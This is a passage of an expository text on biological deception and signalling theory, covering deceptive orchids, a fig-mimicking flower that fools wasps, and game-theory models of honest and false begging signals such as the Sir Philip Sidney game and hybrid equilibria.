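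Later studies of the same orchid mostly failed to find the effect in natural populations. In a comparison of 22 populations, signs of it appeared only in the most uneven one, where one colour made up 7 per cent of the plants. Frequency dependence could still be operating, though. If selection had already brought each population to its own balance, the two colours would be equally successful everywhere, and success would show no link to rarity. A study that tracked pollen in 2017 is harder to reconcile with Heinrich's idea. On his account, disappointed bees should often switch colours and carry pollen between yellow and purple flowers, but the study found no predominance of switching.

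Experiments on other deceptive orchids have also found no advantage for rare forms. In *Psychilis monensis*, researchers painted the lips of flowers to create three colour forms. In *Tolumnia variegata*, which has fragrant and odourless flowers, researchers set up plots with different proportions of the two.

Braunschmid and Dötterl extended the test to scent that varies continuously. They worked with the lady's slipper, *Cypripedium calceolus*, at two sites in the Austrian Alps. Its flowers trap insects briefly and release them through a narrow exit, where they brush against the pollen. The researchers collected the scent of individual flowers and found 57 compounds in all. To score how unusual a flower was, they took its average difference from every other flower in the population:

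$$R_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} D_{ik}.$$

Here *n* is the number of flowers and *D*<sub>ik</sub> measures how much the scents of flowers *i* and *k* differ. A flower with a typical scent has a low score because many others smell like it.

Among the 106 flowers analysed, the rarity of a flower's scent did not predict whether it produced fruit. At one site, the flowers that fruited had slightly more ordinary scents than the rest (average rarity scores of 38 and 43), while at the other they had slightly rarer ones (48 and 43). The result held whether the researchers looked at the proportions of the compounds, their presence or absence, or the total amount of scent. But scent differences that instruments can measure may not matter to bees. More than 30 insect species pollinate this orchid, and many of them may encounter too few of its flowers to learn anything about its scent.

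The pyramidal orchid at first seems to fit Heinrich's idea better. Sasso and colleagues counted fruits on 245 white and pink plants in two populations in southern Italy. White plants were rarer in both populations, and they produced more fruits than pink ones.

| | Vietri di Potenza | Diga del Camastra |
|---|---|---|
| White plants in the population | 44% | 34% |
| Fruits per plant, white | 11.5 | 14.0 |
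| Fruits per plant, pink | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Flowers per plant, white | 36.8 | 58.0 |
| Flowers per plant, pink | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| Fruits per 100 flowers, white | 31 | 24 |
| Fruits per 100 flowers, pink | 14 | 13 |

The last two rows are calculated from the averages above them. White plants did better at both sites, but this could be because pollinators prefer white flowers however common they are. If rarity were the cause, the advantage should be greater at Diga del Camastra, where white plants were scarcer. White plants there did have a greater advantage in fruits per plant, with 2.2 times as many as pink plants, compared with 1.6 times at Vietri. But their advantage in fruits per flower was smaller there, at 1.9 times compared with 2.3 times at Vietri. Two populations are too few to settle the matter, and Sasso and colleagues say that their comparison cannot demonstrate frequency dependence.

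White and pink plants also differ in scent. Linalool, a common floral compound, made up about 11 per cent of the scent of white plants and 3 per cent of that of pink ones. Insects might use scent to tell the two forms apart, or they might simply prefer one scent to the other. In another deceptive orchid, *Orchis mascula*, rare white plants increased the success of their purple neighbours, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that each form gains at the other's expense.

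Aguiar and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis that offers a simpler explanation for the variety of deceptive orchids. Insects that find nectar keep returning to the kind of flower that supplied it, which works against plants that look unusual. If no flower has nectar, insects don't develop this habit, and differences between plants can accumulate without giving any plant an advantage. Aguiar and colleagues object that most of the studies measured fruits, which depend on water and nutrients as well as on pollinators. That is a fair reason to watch the insects too, but selection acts on reproduction, so an advantage that seldom shows up in fruits is probably small or confined to very rare forms.

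### Why insects keep visiting

The studies of colour and scent compare empty flowers with each other. Insects visit empty flowers only because other flowers have nectar, so the proportion of flowers in the neighbourhood that are empty matters more to an insect than the proportion that are yellow. This is a separate kind of frequency dependence, so the failure to find an advantage for rare colours is not evidence against it.

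A food-seeking insect usually loses only a few seconds and the energy of a short flight when it visits an empty flower. If it loses a tenth as much on a wasted visit as it gains from a full flower, the threshold for aggressive mimics implies that it should keep trying similar flowers until more than 91 per cent are empty. Insects that have learnt to recognise a particular orchid can avoid it sooner, but new insects that have not learnt this appear each year.

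Selection for an innate avoidance of deceptive orchids is probably weak in insects. The lady's slipper has so many pollinating species that no single one may meet it often. At one of the Austrian sites, only 18 of 210 sampled flowers produced fruit, so successful deception was rare there. An insect that avoided every flower resembling the orchid would miss real meals every day to avoid an occasional wasted visit. The orchid, by contrast, can't produce cross-pollinated seeds unless some insects make the mistake.

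Sexual deception can harm its victims more. Males waste time and energy on the flowers, and some ejaculate. But a choosier male would also pass over some real females. If avoiding every flower meant missing a tenth of the available females, it would benefit him only if visiting the flowers made him lose more than a tenth of his matings. Females could evolve a scent that the orchid does not copy, but the first females with the new scent might attract fewer males, since males respond to the usual one.

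Brood-site deception can also harm the pollinator, because a female fly that lays her eggs on a flower resembling carrion may lose them. She also cannot easily avoid these flowers, because they smell much like the real carrion she needs for her eggs.

### A flower that deceives wasps and feeds flies

*Heterostemma ficoides*, a climbing plant from northern Thailand, deceives one of its pollinators and rewards another. It belongs to the milkweed family, but its round, fleshy flowers look very much like figs. They are up to 2 centimetres across and have a small opening at the top. The botanist Aroonrat Kidyoo told Shanahan (2026, *The Flower That Stole A Fig's Identity*) that when she and her colleagues first handled the flowers, they thought they had collected a fig by mistake and almost abandoned the plant.

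A fig is a hollow chamber lined with tiny flowers. Female fig wasps find figs by scent, squeeze in through the opening and pollinate the flowers while trying to lay eggs. *Fake figs, fooled wasps, and another extraordinary Apocynaceae pollination system* (Ollerton 2026) describes how Kidyoo and her colleagues found *Kradibia* wasps, which normally pollinate the fig *Ficus heterophylla*, entering the flowers of a *Heterostemma* species. The flowers smelled more like figs ready for pollination than like the flowers of a related *Heterostemma*. In behavioural tests, the scent of open flowers attracted the wasps, but the scent of unopened buds did not.

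Inside the flower, the wasps search for places to lay eggs and find none. Some die there, but more than 80 per cent of the observed wasps escaped, often carrying pollinia on their legs into another *Heterostemma* flower.

The wasps may not be able to become much more careful, because many figs deceive their own pollinators. More than 300 fig species have separate male and female trees. *How to be a dioecious fig* explains that wasps can breed only in the figs of male trees, so those that enter female figs leave no offspring. A wasp that rejected every doubtful fig might never find a place to breed. *Heterostemma* flowers exploit a response that persists even though it regularly leads wasps into figs where they cannot breed, but nobody has measured how much the flowers add to the wasps' losses.

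The plant's most important pollinator seems to be a tiny phorid fly of the genus *Megaselia*. Female flies lay their eggs in the flowers and carry pollinia away on their mouthparts. The flowers later fall to the forest floor, where the larvae feed and develop in the decaying tissue. The plant has no further use for a fallen flower, so providing this reward probably does it little harm.

The same flower is therefore an honest signal of a breeding site to a fly and a false one to a wasp. If *Heterostemma* became so common that wasps did better to avoid anything with its scent, the plant would lose them as pollinators. Flies would still have a reason to visit, because their larvae develop in the flowers.

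## How honest and false signals can coexist

Hoverflies and wasps are separate species, so the share of banded insects that can sting depends partly on factors unrelated to deception, such as the supply of wasp nests. When members of one species signal to each other, the same individual can often send a true or a false signal, and selection can change the proportion directly. Begging chicks are the standard example. Parents benefit from feeding a hungry chick, but a chick that isn't hungry may still gain by begging.

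### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Maynard Smith turned this conflict into a simple game in 1991 and named it after Sir Philip Sidney. In the story behind the name, a wounded officer must either give his last water to a begging soldier or keep it (University of Maryland, *Sir Philip Sydney Game*). Biologists usually replace the officer with a parent and the soldier with its chick.

Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, model a chick that can signal to a parent with food. The chick is needy with probability *p* and otherwise healthy, and only the chick knows which. It either signals or stays silent, and the parent then either gives it some food or keeps the food. A chick that stays silent and is fed has a fitness of 1. Signalling lowers the chick's fitness by *c*, and going without food lowers it by *a* if the chick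 is needy or by a smaller amount, *b*, if it is healthy. The parent's fitness is 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − *d* if it gives the food up.

Parent and chick share genes, so selection on each also depends on how its behaviour affects the other. If their relatedness is *k*, a gain or loss to one counts as *k* times that amount for the other. For a parent and its offspring, *k* is usually ½.

When a parent feeds a needy chick, it loses *d* and the chick gains *a*, which is worth *ka* to the parent. The parent therefore benefits if *ka* is greater than *d*. By the same reasoning, it benefits from feeding a healthy chick only if *kb* is greater than *d*. The parent wants to know the chick's state when the first condition holds and the second does not, which means when

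$$a > \frac{d}{k} > b.$$

A chick that takes food harms its parent, which reduces the chick's inclusive fitness by *kd*. Food is therefore worth *a* − *kd* to a needy chick and *b* − *kd* to a healthy one. If *b* is greater than *kd*, a healthy chick wants food that its parent would do better to keep.

Suppose that *k* is 0.5, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.35.

| | Needy chick | Healthy chick |
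|---|---|---|
| Value of the food to the chick | 0.725 | 0.325 |
| Value to the parent of feeding it | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Both kinds of chick want the food, but the parent wants only the needy kind to have it. The parent's preference depends on how closely it is related to the chick. With the same losses and benefits, a parent related to the chick by less than 0.39 would feed neither kind, and one related by more than 0.7 would gain by feeding both.

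### When honesty is stable

Suppose parents feed every chick that signals and no others. A needy chick does well to signal if the food is worth at least as much as the signal costs. A healthy chick does well to stay silent if the signal costs at least as much as the food is worth. Both conditions hold when

$$a - kd \ge c \ge b - kd.$$

In the example, only needy chicks signal when the cost is between 0.325 and 0.725, so parents can trust the signal. This is an honest equilibrium, also called a separating one because the two kinds of chick behave differently. The cost is the same for every chick, but only a needy chick gains enough from the food to outweigh it.

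The game also has pooling equilibria, in which needy and healthy chicks behave alike and parents learn nothing. Silence can persist even where honest signalling would also be stable, because a chick that signals to unresponsive parents only loses *c*, and parents gain nothing by being ready to respond when no chick signals.

Animals may even do better without signalling. Suppose signalling reduces a chick's fitness by 0.325, the smallest reduction that stops healthy chicks from pretending to be needy. Each time a needy chick signals, its parent gains 0.10 by feeding it but loses half of the chick's 0.325, or about 0.16. The parent would do better if chicks never signalled and it never fed them.

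Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann's *Signalling Among Relatives. I. When is signalling too costly?* (1997) showed that honest signalling can be stable and still leave both sides worse off than they would be without signals. In the example, if 60 per cent of chicks are needy, parents that fed every chick without a signal would have an average fitness of 1.15, counting their share of the chick's, compared with 1.09 under honest signalling. Chicks would average 1.33 without signalling and 1.00 with it. Anyone who explains honesty by high signalling costs therefore also has to explain why the population signals at all.

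### The handicap principle and its critics

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals are reliable because they handicap the signaler. A long tail, for example, makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators. If only strong males can bear this handicap, peahens can rely on a long tail as a sign of strength. This idea, known as the handicap principle, remained controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which such signals were honest and stable. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game* (2013), biologists then tended to assume that any lasting signal must substantially handicap the signaler.

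Researchers have often looked for these costs and failed to find them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman told Quanta Magazine that in most bird species, begging takes little effort and does not attract predators. Kane and Zollman cite similar results for crowing roosters and singing birds, but also cite work on begging and predation that found a high cost.

In the Sidney game, one number, *c*, stands for two different costs. One is the cost that a needy chick pays for a true signal, and the other is the cost that a healthy chick would pay for a false one. If we call these *c*<sub>N</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub>, the conditions for honesty become

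$$c_N \le a - kd \quad \text{and} \quad c_H \ge b - kd.$$

Only the second condition stops healthy chicks from lying. If a false signal reduced a healthy chick's fitness by 0.325 or more, the population would still be honest even if a true signal did not reduce a needy chick's fitness.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, used a deliberately extreme model to show that honest signals need not be costly. In the model, animals can advertise any quality up to their true level at no cost, but any exaggeration is fatal. Every animal therefore advertises its true quality. They also showed that a less drastic penalty can keep signals honest at almost no cost, if the cost rises steeply enough as soon as an animal exaggerates.

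Lachmann and colleagues compared the peacock's tail with the black throat patch of male sparrows, a common, though disputed, example of a signal of fighting ability that barely handicaps its bearer. A rival can test a sparrow's strength by starting a fight, and other sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate their strength. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates, because it shows only later, in her offspring. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expected signals to handicap the sender little where the two sides' interests coincide or where receivers can check the signal, and to be a greater handicap elsewhere. A sparrow that misreads an honest patch may start a needless fight, so selection should favour signals that are easy to read accurately.

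Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the argument to games in which receivers can give any amount of a resource. Let *B*(*z*) be the benefit to the sender of getting an amount *z*, and let *ẑ* be the amount that the receiver would give if it knew the sender's true quality. The signal adds a further effect, *T*(*z*), so the sender's fitness is *B* + *T*. For honesty to be stable, this sum must be greatest at *ẑ*, so that the sender does best by asking for exactly what the receiver wants to give. Near *ẑ*, they write the effect of the signal as

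$$T(z) = D - B'(\hat z)\,(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac12 B''(\hat z) + \varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

The second term cancels the sender's incentive to ask for slightly more. If *ε* is positive, the third makes any departure from *ẑ* worse for the sender. The first term, *D*, is what the sender gains or loses by sending the honest signal. It may differ between senders of different quality, but it raises or lowers a sender's whole fitness curve without moving the peak. Honesty is therefore stable whether the honest signal itself harms the sender, benefits it or does neither. Számadó and colleagues add that many readers have misunderstood Grafen's model. Signals in the model are honest because an increase in the signal harms low-quality males more than high-quality ones, and the signals are efficient rather than wasteful.

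People seem to respond to incentives as this argument predicts. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) had 196 students in Budapest play a game in which high- and low-quality senders tried to win 1,200 forints from a receiver who wanted to reward only high quality. The researchers varied whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the stronger of two signals, sent it free or received 100 forints for sending it. They separately varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one. In the condition designed to produce honesty, the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more, which exceeded the prize, and high-quality senders 200 more. This extra cost affected honesty much more than the price high-quality senders paid. Signals were highly reliable even when high-quality senders made money by sending them.

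The critics are right that honesty doesn't require waste, but honest signals may still be costly. If the cost of begging is that it attracts hawks, a hungry chick and a well-fed one take the same risk, so *c*<sub>N</sub> and *c*<sub>H</sub> are equal. Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging would then be costly, and point out that selection favours senders that can produce the same signal at a lower cost. If chicks evolved a safer way to beg, and the cost fell from 0.40 to 0.30, it would drop below the 0.325 needed to keep healthy chicks honest. Costs that receivers impose, such as attacks on sparrows that exaggerate their signals, maintain honesty more reliably because senders cannot evolve to reduce them as easily.

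### When signals are too cheap for honesty

Suppose that a chick loses only 0.13 by signalling. If all chicks were honest and parents trusted them, a healthy chick that lied would gain 0.325 − 0.13 = 0.195, so lying would spread. If 20 per cent of chicks are needy and every chick signals, a parent that feeds signallers gains 0.10 one time in five and loses 0.10 the other four times, so it does better to stop feeding them. But when few parents respond, a healthy chick that signals usually loses 0.13 and gets no food, so it does better to keep quiet. Signals then come mostly from needy chicks, and parents again benefit from responding.

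No combination of fixed habits is stable in this cycle, but a mixture can be in balance. Let *q* be the probability that a parent feeds a chick that signals. A healthy chick that signals pays *c* for certain and gets food worth *b* − *kd* with probability *q*. Lying and silence are equally good when *q*(*b* − *kd*) = *c*, so

$$q = \frac{c}{b-kd} = \frac{0.13}{0.325} = 0.4.$$

Now let *x* be the probability that a chick that signals is needy. A parent that feeds it gains *ka* − *d* with probability *x* and loses *d* − *kb* otherwise. Feeding and refusing are equally good when *x*(*ka* − *d*) = (1 − *x*)(*d* − *kb*), so

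$$x = \frac{d-kb}{k(a-b)} = \frac{0.10}{0.20} = 0.5.$$

A bird that meets a banded insect faces the same kind of threshold, but here the chicks' behaviour adjusts until the chance equals the threshold.

If every needy chick signals, and healthy chicks signal with probability *n*, then

$$x = \frac{p}{p+n(1-p)}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad n = \frac{p(1-x)}{(1-p)x} = 0.25.$$

Of every 100 chicks, 20 are needy, and all of these signal. Of the 80 healthy chicks, 20 also signal, so half of all signals are false. Parents believe 40 per cent of signals, so they feed 16 of the 40 chicks that signal, on average 8 needy and 8 healthy. The other 12 needy chicks go hungry.

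Needy chicks gain by continuing to signal. Food is worth 0.725 to them, so a 40 per cent chance of it is worth 0.29, more than twice what they lose by signalling. They would stop only if parents fed them in response to fewer than about 18 per cent of signals.

In a hybrid equilibrium, some senders signal falsely and receivers believe the signal only some of the time. When chicks signal need to their parents, this equilibrium exists if signalling reduces a chick's fitness, but too little to keep healthy chicks honest. Parents must also lose by feeding every chick, which in this example means that fewer than half of chicks are needy. If more than half were needy, parents would gain by feeding every chick that signalled, even if all of them did.

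As in the Hawk–Dove game, the same averages could come from distinct types or from individuals that vary their behaviour. Kane and Zollman describe distinct types. In the example, a quarter of chicks would signal regardless of their state and the rest would always be honest, while 40 per cent of parents would respond to every signal and the rest would respond to none.

By most of the definitions discussed earlier, the healthy chicks' signals are deceptive, because they make the truth seem less likely. The probability that a chick is healthy is 80 per cent overall, but it falls to 50 per cent if the chick signals and rises to 100 per cent if it stays silent.

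Hybrid equilibria also appear in models of signals other than begging. Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013), in *Between cheap and costly signals*, propose partial honesty as a general alternative to explanations that require high costs. In the peacock version, which Zollman described to Quanta Magazine, strong males always grow long tails but only some weak males do, and peahens accept some long-tailed males and reject others. Wagner, in *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, found similar mixtures in an economic model where workers use education to signal ability to employers.

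### What a higher cost changes

A higher cost *c* does not reduce lying in the hybrid equilibrium, because *c* appears only in the formula for how often parents believe the signal.

| Cost of signalling | Healthy chicks that signal | Signals that are false | Signals that parents believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0325 | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.13 | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.26 | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Above 0.325, up to 0.725 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

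Doubling the cost from 0.13 to 0.26 doubles the share of signals that parents believe, from 40 to 80 per cent, but does not change the rate of lying. Healthy chicks lie less when the cost first rises, but this makes signals more reliable, so parents respond more often and lying becomes worthwhile again. This adjustment can continue until the cost reaches 0.325, when parents believe every signal. Above that cost, parents cannot become any more trusting, and lying stops.

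The rate of lying depends instead on the parents' gains and losses, and on how many chicks are needy. Suppose food becomes easier to find, so that *d*, the parent's loss from feeding a chick, falls from 0.35 to 0.30. A parent now has a net gain of 0.15 from feeding a needy chick and a net loss of 0.05 from feeding a healthy one, so it can tolerate three false signals for every true one. Healthy chicks then lie 75 per cent of the time instead of 25, while parents believe signals slightly less often, 37 per cent of the time instead of 40. If *d* stays at 0.35 but the share of needy chicks falls from 20 to 10 per cent, healthy chicks lie about 11 per cent of the time. Half of all signals are still false, because there are fewer true ones too.

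A biologist who found that half of all begging was false therefore could not infer that begging reduces a chick's fitness only slightly. To estimate the reduction with this model, they would need to know how often parents respond and how much healthy chicks gain from food.

At the hybrid equilibrium, parents do equally well whether they respond to a signal or ignore it, because the benefit of feeding needy chicks exactly cancels the loss from feeding healthy ones. The signals are therefore "honest on average", in Searcy and Nowicki's phrase, only in the weakest sense. Parents also bear half of what their chicks lose by signalling, so in the example they average 0.026 less than if no chick signalled and no parent gave food. Only the needy chicks benefit, by 0.16 each on average, and a healthy chick does no better by lying than by keeping quiet.

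This result differs from the one for Batesian mimics. If hoverflies are rare, a bird can benefit greatly from avoiding banded insects, because nothing makes hoverflies multiply until that benefit disappears. In the Sidney game, however, healthy chicks lie more whenever parents have any reason to trust them more.

The hybrid equilibrium also does not explain signals that carry no fitness penalty, because in the formula the share of signals that parents believe approaches zero as *c* does. If lying carries no penalty, a healthy chick will lie for even the smallest chance of food, and parents can remove the benefit of lying only by never responding.

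Signals that cost nothing can still carry information in some other games. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated random games with such signals, each with three states, three signals and three responses. They measured common interest by whether sender and receiver ranked the responses in the same order. In rare cases, a game had an equilibrium with informative signals even though the two sides' rankings were exact opposites in every state. In these equilibria, the sender used the same signal in more than one state, and the receiver could not choose its favourite response to one state without risking a very bad result in another. Some of these equilibria were fragile, because one side could stop communicating without losing anything. Informative signals were more common in games where the two sides' interests were closer.

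The hybrid equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, since neither chicks nor parents can gain by changing their behaviour, but Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that it is not an ESS. A mutant chick that lies more often does as well as the others while parents respond 40 per cent of the time. In the Hawk–Dove game, extra Hawks soon suffer because they meet each other, but chicks play against parents, so extra liars do no worse until parents change their behaviour. Whether a population stays near the mixture therefore depends on how chicks and parents change over time.

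### Liars from a separate class

Other models allow false signals to persist for different reasons. The best known comes from Johnstone and Grafen's *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (1993), which concluded that signalling will almost never be perfectly honest. Their version of the Sidney game has two kinds of beneficiary. Those closely related to the donor signal only when they are thirsty, while distant relatives always signal. A distant relative has more to gain by lying because it shares less of the donor's loss. In their example, signalling also harms it less.

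Donors can't tell close relatives from distant ones, and they believe every signal. This benefits them as long as distant relatives are uncommon. Hamblin (2007), in *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, sets out the payoffs. Suppose that close relatives have a relatedness of 0.5 and signalling reduces their chance of survival by 40 per cent, while distant relatives have a relatedness of 0.2 and signalling reduces theirs by 10 per cent. An animal that isn't thirsty has an 80 per cent chance of surviving without water, as does a donor that gives its water away. If 60 per cent of beneficiaries are thirsty, a donor that responds to signals gains 0.06 per close relative it meets and loses about 0.08 per distant one, so it should believe signals unless distant relatives make up more than about 44 per cent of beneficiaries.

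The model shows that honest signallers can support a minority of liars, but it assumes the proportion of liars, whereas in the hybrid equilibrium that proportion follows from the payoffs. Distant relatives do not lie less when they become more common. If their numbers pass the limit, donors stop responding, and nothing in the model brings the numbers down again.

The figures above differ from the original example only in the cost of signalling for distant relatives, which Johnstone and Grafen set at 0.3. Hamblin found that this value broke one of their own conditions. A distant relative that was not thirsty would have scored 0.86 by signalling and 1.00 by staying silent, so it would not have lied. Lowering the cost to 0.1 raises the score for signalling to 1.06 and restores the equilibrium.

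Hamblin and Hurd (2009) raised a more serious objection in *When will evolution lead to deceptive signaling in the Sir Philip Sidney game?* The corrected game has another stable outcome, in which nobody signals and donors always give away their water. In Hamblin's earlier calculations, animals averaged 1.32 in that outcome and 1.16 in the one with liars. Hamblin and Hurd found that simulated populations with random starting strategies were far more likely to end up without signals.

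Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, reached a similar conclusion about Maynard Smith's original game. They used computer agents that learn from rewards, and in most cases donors learnt to give without a signal. But in each set of runs the beneficiary was either always or never thirsty, so a signal could not give the donor any new information. These results are weak evidence about cases in which need varies and the donor has to find out about it.

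Giving to everyone is also not a stable alternative in the hybrid example. Only 20 per cent of chicks are needy, so a parent that feeds a chick without knowing its state loses 0.06 on average. The competing outcome to partial honesty is that chicks stay silent and parents give nothing.

The distant relatives in Johnstone and Grafen's model may not be dishonest. Hamblin cites a 2005 paper in which Hurd and Enquist criticised calling outcomes of this kind "honest" or "dishonest". There are four kinds of beneficiary, since each can be close or distant and thirsty or not, but a beneficiary can only signal or stay silent, so its behaviour can't show which of the four kinds it is. A distant relative that signals when it isn't thirsty is lying if the signal means "I am thirsty", but telling the truth if it means "I would benefit enough from water to make this signal worthwhile". Biologists would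 have to choose between these meanings before they could count the dishonest signals.

### Bluffing that opponents punish

Animals in a contest can bluff even when making a threat carries no penalty in itself. The penalty for a lie comes from the opponent. In 2000 Szabolcs Számadó described mixtures of honest and cheating animals in a model of aggression, and Kane and Zollman regard these mixtures as most similar to the hybrid equilibrium.

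An invented contest shows how this can limit bluffing. Half the animals are strong and half are weak, and they compete for a prize worth 6. Each animal first claims to be strong or admits to being weak. Strong animals always claim to be strong and attack any rival that makes the same claim. A weak animal loses 4 if a strong one attacks it. When two equally matched animals fight, each loses 2 but has an even chance of winning the prize, so each gains 1 on average. Honest weak animals give way to any rival that claims to be strong, and fight each other.

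A bluffer takes the whole prize from honest weak animals, loses 4 to strong ones and gains 1 on average against another bluffer. If a quarter of the weak animals bluff, a bluffer averages

$$0.375 \times 6 + 0.125 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0.375.$$

An honest weak animal gains 1 when it meets another of its kind, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time, and nothing otherwise, so it also averages 0.375. If bluffers become more common, they meet fewer honest weak animals to exploit. They then do worse than the honest weak animals, and their numbers fall.

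Honest weak animals do well to believe every claim of strength, because 80 per cent of the animals that make one are strong. Challenging a rival is far from worthwhile for them, so they don't become more trusting when bluffing becomes more dangerous. A harsher penalty therefore reduces lying in this contest, unlike in the Sidney game. If a weak animal lost 4.5 in a fight with a strong one, only an eighth of weak animals would bluff, and if it lost 5, none would.

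A stable mixture of honest and false signals depends on bluffers being unable to escape unharmed. If a weak animal could signal that it was strong and then withdraw safely from any rival that gave the same signal, bluffing would spread until the signal no longer indicated strength, as in Maynard Smith's argument about threats.

### Several listeners at once

The chick in the Sidney game signals to one parent, but many signals reach several kinds of receiver. In *Why Animals Lie*, Rowell, Ellner and Reeve (2006) modelled signals that different listeners respond to differently. For example, a male might use the same call to attract females and keep rivals away. Partial honesty may then bring him a better combination of responses than complete honesty or constant lying.

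Suppose a rival benefits from retreating if more than half of such calls come from strong males, while a female benefits from approaching if more than a fifth do. If weak males call often enough to bring the strong males' share down to exactly half, the rival does equally well by retreating or staying, but the female still gains by approaching. She does better than the parent at the hybrid equilibrium because the rival's doubts limit lying before the strong males' share falls to a fifth.

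Rowell and colleagues also let senders and listeners adjust their behaviour as payoffs change, through learning or evolution. In several applications, including males that bluff competitors for mates or territories, deception readily persisted while listeners kept some trust in the signals. This fits the observation that many animals keep responding to signals they have reason to doubt. It also makes field data harder to interpret, since a call that seems too unreliable for one listener may persist because of its effect on another.

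### Different abilities to deceive

In all these models, every individual of a given type is equally able to lie. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, asked whether individuals with different abilities to deceive could coexist. Each individual in their model has a level of cognitive ability, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two individuals with different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, the deceiver knows what the other wants and can make the other believe anything about the deceiver's intentions. If it fails, or if the two have the same level, each sees what the other really wants.

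Heller and Mohlin found that, in almost all games, a population can be stable only if its members act in the way that gives them the greatest combined payoff. In a population where everyone always takes the same action, nobody keeps more than the lowest level of ability, because extra ability lowers fitness and brings no advantage. Whether deceivers can invade depends on the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest value, across all higher levels, of the fitness lost by having that level divided by its chance of deceiving an individual at the lowest level.

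Suppose the second level costs 0.1 and deceives the lowest level half the time, while the third costs 0.24 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The ratios of cost to success rate are 0.2 and 0.3, so the effective cost of deception is the lower one, 0.2. Cooperation can be stable if an individual gains less than this by exploiting a cooperative partner, say 0.15, but deceivers can invade if the gain is 0.3.

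This cost resembles *c* in the Sidney game, except that a chick bears *c* each time it signals, while an individual with a higher level of ability bears the cost whether or not it meets anyone it can deceive. The conclusion also depends on the strong assumption that individuals with equal ability can read each other perfectly. Under that assumption, a new type can cooperate with its own kind while treating everyone else as the residents do, so less efficient populations are easy to invade.

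Different levels of ability can coexist in some special games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Heller and Mohlin describe a stable population with several such levels. Individuals at higher levels win more often, but maintaining their ability reduces their payoff by as much as the extra wins increase it.

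## How stable the mixtures are

In the begging example, a quarter of healthy chicks beg, and parents feed 40 per cent of the chicks that beg. At this equilibrium, no chick or parent can gain by changing its behaviour, but no real population stays exactly there. Chance may leave a few more healthy chicks begging than usual, and the mixture lasts only if the population then stays near the equilibrium or returns to it.

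An equilibrium is neutrally stable if a population nudged slightly away from it stays nearby, and asymptotically stable if the population returns to it. A marble nudged from the bottom of an ordinary bowl rolls back and settles there, but in a bowl without friction it would roll to and fro for ever. Skyrms's *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* points out that even asymptotic stability doesn't guarantee that a population will reach an equilibrium, because it may start too far away. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction.

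### Why the begging mixture is not an ESS

In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, a reprint of a 1980 paper), the economist Reinhard Selten proved that an evolutionarily stable strategy cannot be mixed if two opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder. The result holds even if each animal has incomplete information about its opponent's role.

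A mutant might beg more often than other healthy chicks but behave like everyone else as a parent. It would do as well as the residents, so only the second condition for an ESS could rule it out. But a mutant parent responds to a begging mutant chick as any other parent would, so the mutant chick again does as well as a resident would. The second condition therefore doesn't rule out the mutant, and the mixture is not an ESS. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)*, a lecture note, reaches the same conclusion in a few lines by using a definition of an ESS that allows no ties.

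Mixtures can be evolutionarily stable strategies (ESSs) when opponents sometimes have the same role. In the invented contest between strong and weak animals, two weak animals can meet, so extra bluffers meet each other more often and immediately do worse. A mutant that bluffs more or less often than the residents therefore can't invade.

Wagner suggests that biologists have paid little attention to mixtures in games with two roles because they usually look for an ESS. But a mixture can persist without being an ESS.

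### Circling the equilibrium

Suppose that a share *n* of chicks always beg and the rest beg only when needy, while a share *q* of parents feed any chick that begs and the rest feed none. With the earlier payoffs, the replicator equations are

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = 0.26\,n(1-n)(q-0.4), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 0.08\,q(1-q)(0.25-n).$$

The 0.26 is the value of food to a healthy chick (0.325) multiplied by the share of chicks that are healthy (80 per cent). The 0.08 is a parent's loss from feeding a healthy chick (0.10) multiplied by the same share. Lying spreads when parents feed more than 40 per cent of begging chicks, and trust spreads when fewer than 25 per cent of healthy chicks lie.

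If something raises the parents' response from 40 to 50 per cent, the population goes through these stages and then starts again.

| Stage | Healthy chicks that beg | Begging that is false | Begging that parents reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is highest | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Lying is most common | 42% | 63% | 40% |
| Trust is lowest | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| Lying is least common | 12% | 32% | 40% |

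A circuit takes roughly 200 generations, if each unit of time is one generation. The swings neither grow nor shrink, so the equilibrium is neutrally stable. Over a full circuit, the rate of lying averages exactly 25 per cent and the rate of trust exactly 40 per cent, but a biologist who sampled one generation might find that a third, or nearly two-thirds, of begging was false.

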